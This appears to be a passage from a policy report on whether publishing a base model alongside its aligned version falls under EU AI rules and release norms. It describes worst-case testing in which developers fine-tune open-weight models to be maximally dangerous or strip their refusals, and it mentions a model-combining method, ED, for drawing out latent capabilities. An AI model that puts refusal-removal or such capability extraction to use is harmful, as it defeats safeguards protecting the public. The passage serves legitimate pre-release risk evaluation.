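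The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI depend on the amount of computation used in training. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers have transparency and copyright duties for models above 10²³ operations, and must also assess and reduce serious risks for models above 10²⁵. The EU's 2025 code of practice describes how to meet these duties. An aligned model's total includes the computation used to train its base model, so the two will usually fall on the same side of each threshold.

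The code's safety chapter could still apply to the decision to publish a base model alongside its aligned version. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers of the most advanced models must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. A developer could reasonably treat publishing an earlier checkpoint as covered by this requirement.

In its section on open-weight models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts releases into seven levels of access, from fully closed models to those with public weights, data and code. A developer that publishes only an aligned model and one that also publishes the base model would both fall under "open-weight", because the scale is based on how much of a model's development the public can see, not on how many versions of the model people can combine.

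*Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares practice in several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly. Guidance on testing is more specific but focuses on fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that worst-case assessments of open-weight models include malicious fine-tuning.

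Some developers already do this kind of testing. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned internal versions to be as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the fine-tuning improved the model's performance, especially in biology, but that it still performed worse on average than OpenAI's closed model o3. The developers of Apertus remove the refusals from every version they consider releasing and give the altered models to outside evaluators.

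A thorough test of this kind probably covers most of the danger from ED as well, because fine-tuning can add knowledge, while ED can only bring out what the two models already contain. A developer that plans to publish a pair could still run ED on it before release, which requires no training. It could then compare ED's answers with those of the base model and a fine-tuned version to see whether the pair adds any further danger.
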